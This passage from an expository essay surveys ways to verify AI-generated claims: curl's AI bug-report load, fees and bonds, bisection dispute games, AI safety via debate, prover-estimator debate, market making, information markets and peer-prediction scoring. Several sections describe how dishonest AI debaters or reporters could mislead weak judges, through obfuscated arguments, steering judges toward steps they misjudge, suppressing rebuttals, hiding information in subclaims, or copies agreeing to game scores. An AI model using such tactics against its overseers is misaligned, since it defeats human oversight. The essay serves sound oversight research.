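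The relief didn't last. The team had to pause its assessments again shortly before a release in early September that announced ten vulnerabilities, Stenberg (2026) says in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*. Stenberg listed 22 more for the next release, on 14 October, which the team brought forward by a few weeks because one of them was serious.

Most of these reporters were not lying, so no bond or fine would have solved this problem. A wrongly classified report can still be useful to maintainers. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) describes 45 findings about curl from an AI scanner. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and four to be neither. A market that paid only for vulnerabilities would have rejected 40 of the findings, including 36 that pointed to bugs worth fixing.

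### Rationing the checkers' time

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this shortage to spread through the economy. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time. In their account, early AI products were mostly chat, images and short pieces of code because users could judge these within seconds. As systems take on longer tasks, more of the work becomes cheap to produce but too expensive to verify. Firms then profit from using it unchecked, while other people bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also worry that there will be too few checkers, since people become experts partly by doing the junior work that AI now takes over.

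This is a theoretical model, and curl's experience fits only part of it. Finding possible bugs did come to take much less effort than assessing them. But the reports also improved, so an hour of assessment in April probably uncovered more real vulnerabilities than an hour in January. How useful an hour of checking is depends on which claims reach the checkers, and a buyer can influence that.

A submission fee can discourage weak bug reports as well as random attempts at a test suite. Suppose a buyer offers a 1,000-dollar bounty for each real bug and spends 200 dollars checking each report. A guesser whose reports cost nothing to write and are real 2 per cent of the time earns an average of 20 dollars per report. The buyer spends an average of 10,000 dollars on checks for each real bug the guesser finds. A careful researcher who spends 300 dollars on a report with a 60 per cent chance of being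 real makes an average profit of 300 dollars. A 25-dollar fee per report makes guessing unprofitable and reduces the researcher's average profit to 275 dollars.

A bond of the same size, which the reporter gets back if the bug is real, works slightly better. The guesser still loses money, but the researcher keeps 290 dollars because she usually gets the bond back. The bond can be this small because the buyer checks every report. The bond in the earlier example had to be 900 dollars because only one claim in nine was checked.

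A team with too many reports can also raise the bond until it receives only as many as it can handle. If reports cost nothing to write, a bond of 176 dollars discourages anyone whose report has less than a 15 per cent chance of being real, and a bond of 1,000 dollars discourages anyone below 50 per cent. Raising the bond may be a mistake, though, because a 15 per cent chance of a serious hole may well be worth 200 dollars to investigate. People who find a hole can also publish it or sell it to an attacker, and both options become more attractive if they are charged to report it. A volunteer project that pays nothing is unlikely to collect deposits from people who are doing it a favour. Bonds are better suited to markets where sellers compete for a buyer's money, and token-vote systems already use them to discourage frivolous disputes.

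Reputation can replace a bond for sellers who have no cash. If a seller makes 20 dollars on each honest claim and expects to sell 45 more, losing her account costs her as much as forfeiting a 900-dollar bond. That loss doesn't deter newcomers or anyone who can open another account in a minute, so the buyer has to check new sellers much more often. The buyer also has to limit how many unchecked claims an established seller can have outstanding. Otherwise a seller could build up a good record, submit 200 fabrications at once, and collect about 18,000 dollars while losing a reputation worth only 900.

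An insurer could also post the bond. Catalini and colleagues expect guaranteeing AI output to become a valuable business. At the 11 per cent checking rate, an insurer would lose about 5 dollars on each honest claim, because some are wrongly rejected, and 90 dollars on each fabrication. It could make money only by telling honest sellers from dishonest ones, which is the buyer's original problem. But an insurer that deals with the same seller in many markets has more evidence about that seller than any single buyer does.

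Triage, or sorting reports before examining them fully, helps even when everyone is honest. Suppose a team receives 30 reports in a week, 15 per cent of them real, and has time to examine ten. If it picks ten at random, it will find 1.5 real ones on average. A filter that raised the share of real reports among those ten to 35 per cent would let it find 3.5. The team would still miss one real report on average, and sellers would learn to write reports that pass the filter. The obvious filter is another language model, but Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots.

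From 26 October 2026, Stenberg asks people to report curl vulnerabilities of low or medium severity as public GitHub issues and to send only the more serious ones privately. Anyone can then help assess the less serious reports, but attackers can read them before there is a fix.

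## Using competing AI experts to help a weak judge

Fees, bonds and triage reduce the number of claims that need checking, but they don't make each check cheaper. A buyer can also try to make each check smaller. Two AI systems that stand to gain from opposite verdicts can argue about a claim until their disagreement narrows to a point so small that a person or a simple program can settle it. The judge then needs much less time and skill than the systems do.

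### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Using competing experts works best for long computations. Suppose a seller reports the result of a program that takes 1,048,576 steps, and a challenger who has run the same program reports a different result. The judge has enough computing power to re-run one step but not the whole program.

She asks both parties for the contents of the program's memory after step 524,288, the halfway point. If their answers match, they must part ways somewhere in the second half. If the answers differ, they have already parted ways in the first. She then asks about the middle of the half that is still in dispute, and so on. If the seller's run went wrong at step 700,000, the exchange goes like this:

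| Round | Step the judge asks about | Do the answers match? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | No | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | No | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | Yes | 1 |

After 20 rounds, the parties agree about the memory after step 699,999 and disagree about it after step 700,000. The judge runs that one step and sees who is right.

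The seller can't win by lying about the midpoints, because the last disputed step always starts from a state that the honest party accepted. That state is therefore correct, and when the judge re-runs the step, the result will match the honest party's next state. The same argument protects an honest seller from a dishonest challenger, and either party loses if it stops answering.

Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round, so a dispute over a trillion steps takes 40 rounds. When the memory is large, the parties can exchange short cryptographic fingerprints of it and reveal only the part that the disputed step uses. TrueBit, the system that plants errors for its checkers to find, settles disputes with this kind of game.

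The method reduces the judge's work but not the parties'. The challenger has to run the whole program, and will do so only for a reward such as the seller's bond. A result that nobody challenges goes unchecked. The computation must also give the same result every time. Large neural networks often don't, because different chips can round numbers differently, so two honest parties could get different results and one could unfairly lose the dispute.

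### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar contest for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them made the most useful true statements. The contest is zero-sum. It was meant for training, so that a developer could reward the winner and later use the trained system without holding a debate each time. A market could use the same contest as an oracle.

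"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob points out that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the reply that most weakens the other's case instead of listing everything relevant to the two destinations, so the judge follows a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones. If both play well, Alice's failure to find a better reply is evidence about all the branches they skipped.

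Counting primes shows how this can work for a question with a definite answer. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says there are 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. Those counts add up to 26, so at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob picks the 11. They keep splitting until Alice has to say that a particular number, perhaps 91, is prime when it isn't. The judge checks a few additions and finds that 91 is 7 times 13.

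A judge who can only check a certificate can settle questions in NP. If Alice offers a certificate and Bob may offer an objection, the judge can also settle whether some certificate survives every objection, and each further turn extends this to questions with one more layer of reply. Irving and his co-authors observe that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether a player can win from a given Go position when the number of moves is limited. An amateur who could never list all the possible games can still watch two perfect players finish one and count the score.

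The judge may not have to read much of the debate either. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of places she needs to look at in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies, and they depend on three premises that may not hold outside mathematics.

The theorem assumes optimal play. Both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest debater finds a good reply if one exists. Real systems may miss it. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues describe as an empirical question for any particular setting.

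The judge also has to be right about the last step. Being right on average isn't enough, because a dishonest debater who knows her weaknesses can steer the debate towards a step she would misjudge. If an argument has 1,000 steps and she would misjudge 1 per cent of them, the debater has ten to choose from. The judge needs access to the facts too. If two systems disagree about whether a coin came up heads and nobody can show her the coin, more debate won't help.

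Finally, the claim has to break into pieces that the honest debater can handle. This is easy for a computation, because the challenger already knows the correct state at every midpoint, but for other claims this has been the most troublesome premise.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Suppose Alice claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Bob can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but not to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number. He guesses a range, Alice divides it again, and they repeat this until they reach a single number, which almost certainly isn't a factor. The judge confirms that it isn't, so Alice wins.

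This is the standard example of an obfuscated argument, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain the problem. Alice needn't know where the flaw is either. She only has to split an easy question into pieces that are too hard for both debaters. If the critic chooses among ten pieces in each of six rounds, and only one of the final pieces is flawed, a critic who guesses has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had come up in early debate experiments without anyone designing them.

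One reply is to make Alice write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, instead of revealing only the branch that Bob chooses. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols of this type in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). The honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is. For a legal contract, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras suggest showing the human rater only a small, fixed number of sentences. Their results also cover judges whose verdicts are partly random, and they have formalised the main theorem for that case in Lean.

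For one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, this could replace a week of a specialist's time, costing 4,000 dollars, with perhaps ten minutes on one disputed step, costing about 17 dollars. But somebody has to produce an argument in which every step is small enough to judge, and many true claims don't come with one. For code, a programmer would have to document how and why every line works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with similar efficiency goals but a single prover and no opponent.

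Prover-estimator debate, proposed in the 2025 paper, keeps the branching and gives the critic an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each subclaim, not find the false one. Alice then picks the subclaim to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns money in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction, and loses money if she is wrong. In the last round, the human judge's verdict replaces the next set of estimates.

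Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9 and forecasts that one is false and that her main claim therefore fails. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so she breaks even on average. To profit, she would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is, so a flaw that nobody can find no longer helps her.

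This disadvantages honest provers whose arguments are delicate. Bob can make a correct argument seem doubtful by casting a little doubt on each of many subclaims, so the protocol requires what the paper calls stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if giving each subclaim an extra chance *ε* of being wrong changes the chance that the conclusion is wrong by at most *ρε*.

If 80 of 120 studies found a drug effective, at least 20 of those 80 would have to be wrong before the claim that most studies found it effective became false. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that this happens is at most 4 per cent, however the errors are related, so *ρ* is 4. But a proof with 1,000 steps fails if even one step is wrong. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, it's possible that exactly one always is, so *ρ* is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future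 protocol might send mathematical subclaims to Lean and leave claims based on noisy evidence to debate.

The protocol rejects a prover's claim if she has only unstable arguments for it, even if she knows it is true. An honest prover is sure to win only if she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it. An honest estimator needs neither condition to win on average against a dishonest prover, so the protocol is meant to err by rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones.

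The protocol's practical requirements are harder to judge. With eight subclaims in each of five rounds, random challenges find a single hidden flaw once in 32,768 debates. If *ρ* is 2, the new protocol needs about 32 debates to produce a useful training signal. But the upper bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2³ⁿ, where *n* is the number of subclaims, and for eight subclaims this factor is about 17 million. A trained model might need far less computation than the bound allows, but the paper has no experiments that test this.

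An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, as the version dated July 2026 explains. The guarantee applies to average payoffs rather than to every debate, and it assumes a reliable human at the end. The paper lists systematic human error and debaters who hide information in the subclaims as open problems.

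### Predicting what the judge will end up believing

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed another contest in 2020, under the name "AI safety via market making". It uses two models, here called the predictor and the persuader. For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows:

1. The predictor states the probability that the judge will answer "yes" at the end.
2. The persuader writes an argument meant to move that probability as far as possible, in either direction.
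3. The predictor reads the argument and states a new probability.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the probability stops moving.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and answers, and the developer scores the predictor against her answer.

After training, the developer throws the persuader away and puts questions to the predictor alone.

Suppose the question is whether a bug report describes a real security hole. The predictor starts with a probability of 0.3. The persuader shows a crash, and the probability rises to 0.8. The persuader then points out that the crash needs a setting nobody uses, and the probability falls to 0.4. If no further argument changes it, a well-trained predictor should learn to predict 0.4 at the start.

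The persuader is like a trader who can release news about a company before betting on its shares. If the price doesn't change while such a trader is looking for profit, there is probably no news left that would move it. A stable prediction therefore estimates what the judge would believe after hearing every argument that matters. It also accounts for arguments for any answer, whereas a two-sided debate covers only the two positions the debaters choose.

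But this probability is a prediction of the judge's verdict, and it matches the truth only if hearing all the arguments would lead her there. Suppose a false claim has a persuasive argument behind it, and the only rebuttal uses mathematics that she can't follow. The probability settles at 0.9 even though the claim is false, and no available argument moves it. The predictor is still as accurate as it could be, because it is rewarded for forecasting the verdict, like the trader who expected the buyer's script to reject her working attack. Hubinger accepts that such deceptive equilibria could exist, as they could in debate.

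A persuader might also stop the judge from hearing the rebuttal, for instance with an opening argument that convinces her to ignore everything after it. Hubinger suggests letting each new persuader question the earlier one as part of its argument, so that it can expose the earlier one's lies. This would help with lies that the judge can recognise once somebody points them out.

Some questions take too long to converge. For example, an educated person in 1690 could have been asked whether liberal democracy is a good idea, and people are still arguing about it more than three centuries later. If training always stops after ten rounds, the predictor learns to predict what the judge thinks after ten rounds, which may depend mostly on what she believed beforehand. Training only on questions that converge avoids this, but nobody knows how the predictor would then behave on a question that needs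 far longer.

Market making may also be weaker than debate for questions with long answers. Suppose the judge wants the sum of 1,024 numbers and can add only two at a time. In a debate, Alice splits the total into two halves, Bob disputes one, and they repeat this with the disputed half, so ten rounds are enough. In market making, a judge who trusts only her own additions must do all 1,023 herself.

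Arguments could instead cite the predictor's own answers for the two halves, leaving the judge a single addition. If the predictor is right about short lists, it will learn to be right about longer ones. But a half-trained predictor is often wrong, and wrong answers can support each other. It might justify 8 − 5 = 2 by saying that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify 2 + 5 = 8 by saying that 8 − 5 = 2. With sums, the judge can prevent this by requiring every argument to rely on shorter lists, but it's unclear what the equivalent of a shorter list would be for a question about economic policy.

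Training might not reach the equilibrium. Suppose 58 of 100 coins show heads and the persuader has time to reveal ten. The judge sees only the revealed coins and counts each hidden coin as half a head. If the persuader reveals coins at random, the judge's final estimate will be about 51, so the predictor learns to say 51 at first. Each coin then moves the prediction by about half a head, and the persuader earns something every round. If the predictor never moved from its first answer, the persuader would earn nothing, so the persuader has a reason to stay unpredictable.

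Hubinger replies that this persuader is looking beyond the current round, since it benefits from how its own habits shaped the predictor, while the proposal calls for a persuader that considers only its next argument. Nobody seems to have tested whether ordinary training would produce such a persuader.

### Experiments with language models

The main recent test of market making used prompts instead of training. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, had the same model play both market maker and trader. The market maker gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and the trader wrote an argument to shift that probability. The exchange ended after ten judgements, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers then compared the market maker's last answer with its first.

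They ran this with 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The last answers were more accurate than the first in 58 of the 80 combinations. Some of the changes, in percentage points, were:

| Model | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS (justice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | +7.9 | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | +2.5 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
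| Qwen3 0.6B | −1.5 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.7 | +14.7 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | +5.7 | +6.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | +17.0 | +1.2 | −1.6 |

Mid-sized Qwen models gained the most. Gho and colleagues think that very small models can't use the criticism and that large ones have less room to improve. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to use the method on the strongest systems, though the large Llama model's result on TruthfulQA doesn't fit the pattern.

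The experiment leaves the question about truth and persuasion open. It had no separate judge, so the market maker revised its own opinion rather than predicting someone else's. Any method that makes a model think again might produce similar gains. A trader also can't point out a mistake that it shares with the market maker, and two copies of one model share many mistakes. Gho and colleagues report accuracy up to 8 per cent higher than with debate, but also that debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations. They assumed that both roles act in good faith, so deceptive traders remain untested.

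The original proposal for debate, by Irving and colleagues, included an experiment in which a simple classifier judged images of handwritten digits. Two agents argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal single pixels. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

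Later experiments used a similar setup with text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story the judge hadn't read. The debaters could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was right in half the cases. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60 per cent without help to 88 per cent, and that of weaker models acting as judges from 48 to 76 per cent.

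These results are encouraging, but the judges were weak because they weren't shown the text, and genuine quotations make up for much of that. A judge who can see a whole proof but can't understand it has a different problem. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of weakness with language models. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser was assigned a side at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when they had no such advantage.

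### Paying for information by what it changes

Market making answers questions, but a buyer often wants information to help her make a decision. The seller knows more than she does, so the price she will pay for one piece of information may depend on her not having seen the next. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives a numerical example that fits a bug report.

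Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a program has a security hole. Learning only that a scanner has raised an alarm would lift her estimate to 40 per cent. But the scanner ran on an old version of the program, and anyone who knows both facts would say 20 per cent. She values information by how much it improves her expected logarithmic score, calculated using her beliefs after reading it. The alarm alone is worth 0.31 to her and both facts together are worth 0.04, so a seller who knows both will mention only the alarm.

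The marginal value mechanism delays payment until all the information has been provided. Copies of an AI system add information one after another, until the next copy expects to gain nothing by adding more. The buyer records what she would decide at each stage. At the end, she uses all the information to estimate how much each addition improved her decision, and rewards each copy with that amount minus the price of its information.

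If one copy mentions the alarm and the next mentions the old version, her final estimate is 20 per cent. Scored against that estimate, the first copy loses 0.05 for moving her from 10 to 40 per cent, and the second earns 0.09 for moving her from 40 to 20 per cent. The first copy would have earned 0.04 by giving both facts at once.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh characterise the equilibrium in which every copy makes its best move at every stage. The first copy gives information that is "inextensible", and the others stay silent. Roughly, information is inextensible if nobody can profit by adding to it, or if a further addition would defeat any attempt to do so. The first copy chooses the inextensible piece that looks most valuable to a buyer who has seen nothing else. This resembles opening a debate with a statement that no opponent can refute.

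Such information need not be the best available. In a counterexample from the same paper, the buyer has two options and at first prefers the worse one. One fact would correct her, and choosing the better option is worth 1 to her. A cheap second fact would wrongly change her mind back. A third fact would answer the second, but it costs 100. Nobody will spend 100 to protect a gain of 1, so the first copy withholds the first fact. The authors hope to prove that the loss from this problem can't exceed the cost of defending the truth, but haven't yet.

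That cost could be high for AI-generated claims. A specialist may need a week to write a convincing reply to a misleading one-sentence objection to a proof. The theory also assumes that the buyer draws the right conclusions from whatever she reads. If she doesn't, she will reward the information that impresses her most at the end, as a judge can in market making.

The paper also covers markets where sellers already have the information and only need to hand it over. A buyer can't value information without seeing it, and once she has seen it she no longer needs to pay. An earlier design, the Information Bazaar, avoids this problem by sending a language model to inspect the information and return only what it decides to buy. The new protocol lets that model buy advice about its purchase, lets the model that inspects the advice buy further advice, and so on to a fixed depth.

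Advice about which information to buy should remain available when the judge makes the final decision. Suppose a cook can choose between raw beans, boiled beans and rice. Sellers offer two facts, that raw beans are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. Another seller, advising on which of these to buy, offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. The cook boils the beans if every purchase stays available until the final decision, but rice is the safest choice if the cook never sees that last fact.

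Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that bases decisions only on information already bought. They also built a working server for question-and-answer sites, product inspections and fact-checking, but the paper gives no results from its use.

### Claims that no finite evidence settles

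So far, every argument has ended at something the judge can check. That is harder to arrange for the claim that, from some day onwards, a program will never crash again. A crash tomorrow wouldn't refute the claim, because the last crash may come later, and a year without crashes wouldn't prove it.

A market could bet on whether somebody will prove the claim, but true claims can go unproved. It could also check the claim over a limited range and keep extending the range. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, show how badly this can go with the sentence

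there is a number *x* such that, for every number *y*, *x* ≥ *y*.

The sentence "there is a largest number" is false. But if the market checks only numbers up to 100, the sentence is true, because *x* = 100 works. The same holds for any other limit, so a contract that settled on larger and larger ranges would always pay out as true.

One proposal is to have two players bet on a game about a sentence, such as "there is a number *x* such that, for every number *y*, *x* is at least *y*". The Verifier wins a dollar if the game ends in a true statement, and the Falsifier wins it if the game ends in a false one. The Verifier chooses a number wherever the sentence says "there is", and the Falsifier chooses wherever it says "for every". The Verifier must therefore name *x* first, say 1,000. The Falsifier replies with *y* = 1,001 and wins the dollar, because anyone can check that 1,000 is not at least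 1,001. Players may also name several numbers at once, as long as the list is finite, but the Falsifier can still win by adding one to the largest.

A contract on the sentence gives its holder the right to play as the Verifier. If a competent Falsifier can always win, nobody would pay much for that right, so the contract's price should fall to zero. For the crashing program, the Verifier would name a day, the Falsifier would name some later dates, and the contract would settle based on whether the program crashed on any of those dates.

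The general result uses an idealised market in which every trader is a reasonably fast computer program. The price of every sentence eventually settles, and no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The price goes to 1 if some program playing the Verifier can beat every program playing the Falsifier, and to 0 if some program playing the Falsifier can beat every program playing the Verifier.

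This isn't the same as truth, because a true sentence may have no winning strategy that a program can carry out. One example is the sentence "For every computer program, there is a time by which it will have stopped if it ever stops." It's true, since a program that stops does so at some time. But the Falsifier picks the program, and the Verifier has to name a late enough time for it. No algorithm can do that for all programs, because it could then be used to decide which of them stop. The Falsifier has no winning strategy either, since some time works for each program. The theorem shows that the price of this sentence converges, but doesn't determine the limit.

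A better rule wouldn't remove this limit entirely. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that once sentences can have four alternating layers of "there is" and "for every", no computable contract value ends up at 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one. Practical markets would have a further problem, because playing one side may cost more than playing the other. If finding a good move as the Verifier costs 40 cents in computing, a trader who is certain of winning a dollar will pay at most 60 cents for the contract, and the price will look as if traders doubt the sentence is true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest running a separate market for the players, so that the cost of playing can be added back to the price.

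The game also works only if somebody can check the last statement. A game about whether Bob committed a crime years ago may never reach such a statement. The claim is connected to others that can be checked, such as whether investigators will find evidence or whether office supplies will go missing after someone hires him, but none of these is the claim itself. The paper leaves betting on claims like this as an open problem.

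## Paying for agreement when nobody can check

If an argument never reaches a statement that someone can check, the buyer can only compare the reports with each other. Suppose two language models label a set of claims true or false. Half the claims are true, and each model is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Their labels match when both are right (64 per cent of claims) or both are wrong (4 per cent), so honest models agree 68 per cent of the time. If both always answer "true", they agree every time. A buyer who pays for agreement therefore has the same problem as with the two reviewers paid for matching verdicts.

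She can correct for this by also measuring how often the two models' labels match on different claims, and subtracting that rate from their match rate on the same claim.

| What both models do | Match on the same claim | Match on different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say "true" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Reverse every honest label | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
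| Label honestly, as identical copies of one model | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Go by whether the file has an odd number of pages | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

A model that always gives the same answer now earns nothing, and honest labelling is an equilibrium. If its partner is honest, a model earns 0.18 by labelling honestly, 0 by always saying "true" and −0.18 by reversing its labels.

The reversed labels earn as much as the honest ones because they carry the same information. A buyer who knew about the reversal could undo it, but she can't detect it from the score.

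The copies score 0.50, the highest possible score, even if they are right only half the time. Two independent models that were never wrong would get the same score. A seller paid by this score would therefore do better to run one model twice than to find a second model that makes different mistakes. Reviewers who go by the page count, the shortcut that undermined payments for agreement in the spot-check example, also score 0.50 without reading anything.

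The score also shrinks when most claims have the same answer. If only 5 per cent of programs have a security hole, two honest models with 80 per cent accuracy earn a score of 0.03, so the buyer must pay about five times as much per point to reward the same effort.

### What reports alone cannot show

In the example, no formula based only on the reports can pay more on average for honest labels than for reversed ones, because both produce the same patterns of "true" and "false" with the same frequencies. To tell them apart, the buyer needs information about the claims from outside the reports. If she knows that 90 per cent of the claims are true, she should expect honest models to label 74 per cent of them "true" and reversing models to label 26 per cent "true". A few spot checks would also show her whether the labels are reversed.

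Reviewers are unlikely to reverse all their labels in practice, because they would have to coordinate and would gain nothing. A shared misconception is a more serious problem because it needs no coordination. Suppose every available model has learned from the same textbooks that an inequality always holds, when in fact it sometimes fails. They will all honestly label proofs that rely on it "true", and their reports will look just like those of accurate models examining correct proofs. Better incentives can't help here, because a payment based on reports can at best reveal what the participants believe.

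Rewarding agreement can also lead people to withhold what they know. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish created a game that produced labels for many images by showing two players the same image and giving them points when their descriptions matched. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species.

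Bug reports have the same problem. Suppose 5 per cent of programs have a security hole and each of two reviewers judges programs correctly 80 per cent of the time. A reviewer who finds signs of a hole should put the chance of a real one at only 17 per cent, since most such signs are false alarms. She should put the chance that the other reviewer will report a hole at 30 per cent. If she is paid for matching the other reviewer, she will report "no hole".

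### Scoring a report against other reports

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a solution they called the peer-prediction method. The buyer treats each report as a forecast of another reviewer's report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

In the example, reporting a hole amounts to forecasting a 30 per cent chance that the other reviewer will report one, and reporting "no hole" amounts to forecasting a 21 per cent chance. The reviewer who found signs of a hole believes that 30 per cent is correct, so reporting the hole gives her the higher expected score, −0.61 against −0.64 under the logarithmic rule. She no longer has to expect the other reviewer to agree with her, as long as her report makes agreement more likely than it would otherwise be.

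To calculate these forecasts, the buyer must know how common holes are and how accurate the reviewers are, and the reviewers must believe the same figures. The method also leaves the uninformative equilibrium in place. With the two models from the start of this section, honest labels score −0.63 on average. If both models always output "true", the buyer's formula forecasts a 68 per cent chance of each match, the match always happens, and they score −0.39.

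Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, doesn't require the buyer to know any probabilities. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The payment is

ln(*x* / *y*) + *α* × (score for the prediction)

where *x* is the share of respondents who gave the same answer and *y* is the average share that respondents predicted for it (a geometric average). The score for the prediction is zero if it exactly matches the actual shares, and negative otherwise.

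Suppose 40 per cent of reviewers report a hole, but their average prediction was 25 per cent. The first term is then +0.47 for reviewers who reported a hole and −0.22 for those who didn't. This rewards honesty because people who have seen signs of a hole think such signs are more common than other people do. They therefore expect the average prediction to understate how many reviewers will report a hole, even if they expect to be in the minority.

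Prelec's proof assumes a common prior: all respondents would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. It also assumes that people with the same honest answer make the same predictions about others' answers, and that the crowd is too large for one answer to change the shares noticeably, though later versions work with small groups. If everyone says "true" and predicts that everyone will, both parts of the payment are zero. But with *α* equal to 1, the payments to an honest crowd also add up to zero, so the buyer has to choose a smaller *α* if she wants honest answers to earn more.

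The subtraction in the opening example is the simplest case of a third method, correlated agreement, which Victor Shnayder and colleagues published in 2016. It extends the idea to more than two labels. The buyer works out which pairs of labels occur together more often than they would by chance. For instance, reviewers may often disagree about whether a bug is "serious" or "critical" but rarely confuse either with "harmless". A reviewer earns one point if her label and her partner's form such a pair on the same claim, and loses one point if their labels for two different claims form such a pair.

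This method needs many similar but unrelated claims, and reviewers who treat them all alike. Under those conditions, no joint strategy pays more than honesty, and strategies that ignore the claims pay less. The page-count shortcut is consistent with this result because the proof assumes that each reviewer observes only one thing about a claim, which they can report or distort, and the page count is a second. Real files give reviewers many more things to observe, such as the length of a claim's proof or how confident its prose sounds.

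### A market that settles on its last report

These methods produce payments for separate reports, and the buyer still has to combine them into an estimate. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market that does both. It works as follows:

1. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and replaces the current probability with a new one.
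2. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability *α*.
3. The last report, *r*, takes the place of the outcome. A participant who moved the probability from *q*₀ to *q* earns *r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)), times a scale factor.
4. The last *k* participants receive a flat fee instead.

This is Hanson's logarithmic rule with the last reported probability in place of the outcome. If a reviewer moves the market from 0.5 to 0.8, she earns 0.33 if the last report is 0.9 and loses 0.78 if it is 0.1. The market can also run as an automated market maker, in which a "yes" contract pays 90 cents if the last report is 0.9.

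Honest reporting can be the best strategy here because a participant can't predict which way new evidence will shift later participants' reports. If they believe her report and are honest themselves, her best forecast of the last report is her own current probability.

But a participant can influence the last report by lying, and confident agreement scores better than uncertain agreement even when she has invented the confidence. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example with only one later participant. The market opens at 0.5, and the first participant's private information will move her estimate to either 0.49 or 0.99. The second participant knows almost nothing more. If the first honestly reports 0.49, the second reports about the same, and the first scores −0.69. If she claims 0.99 instead, the second believes her, and she scores −0.06.

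The solution is to collect enough independent evidence after each scored report to outweigh a lie. Srinivasan and colleagues derive a formula for *k*, the number of later reports needed. For reviewers who judge a claim correctly 80 per cent of the time, *k* is six. More reports are needed if a participant could plausibly hold either of two very similar beliefs, because she then loses little by claiming the wrong one.

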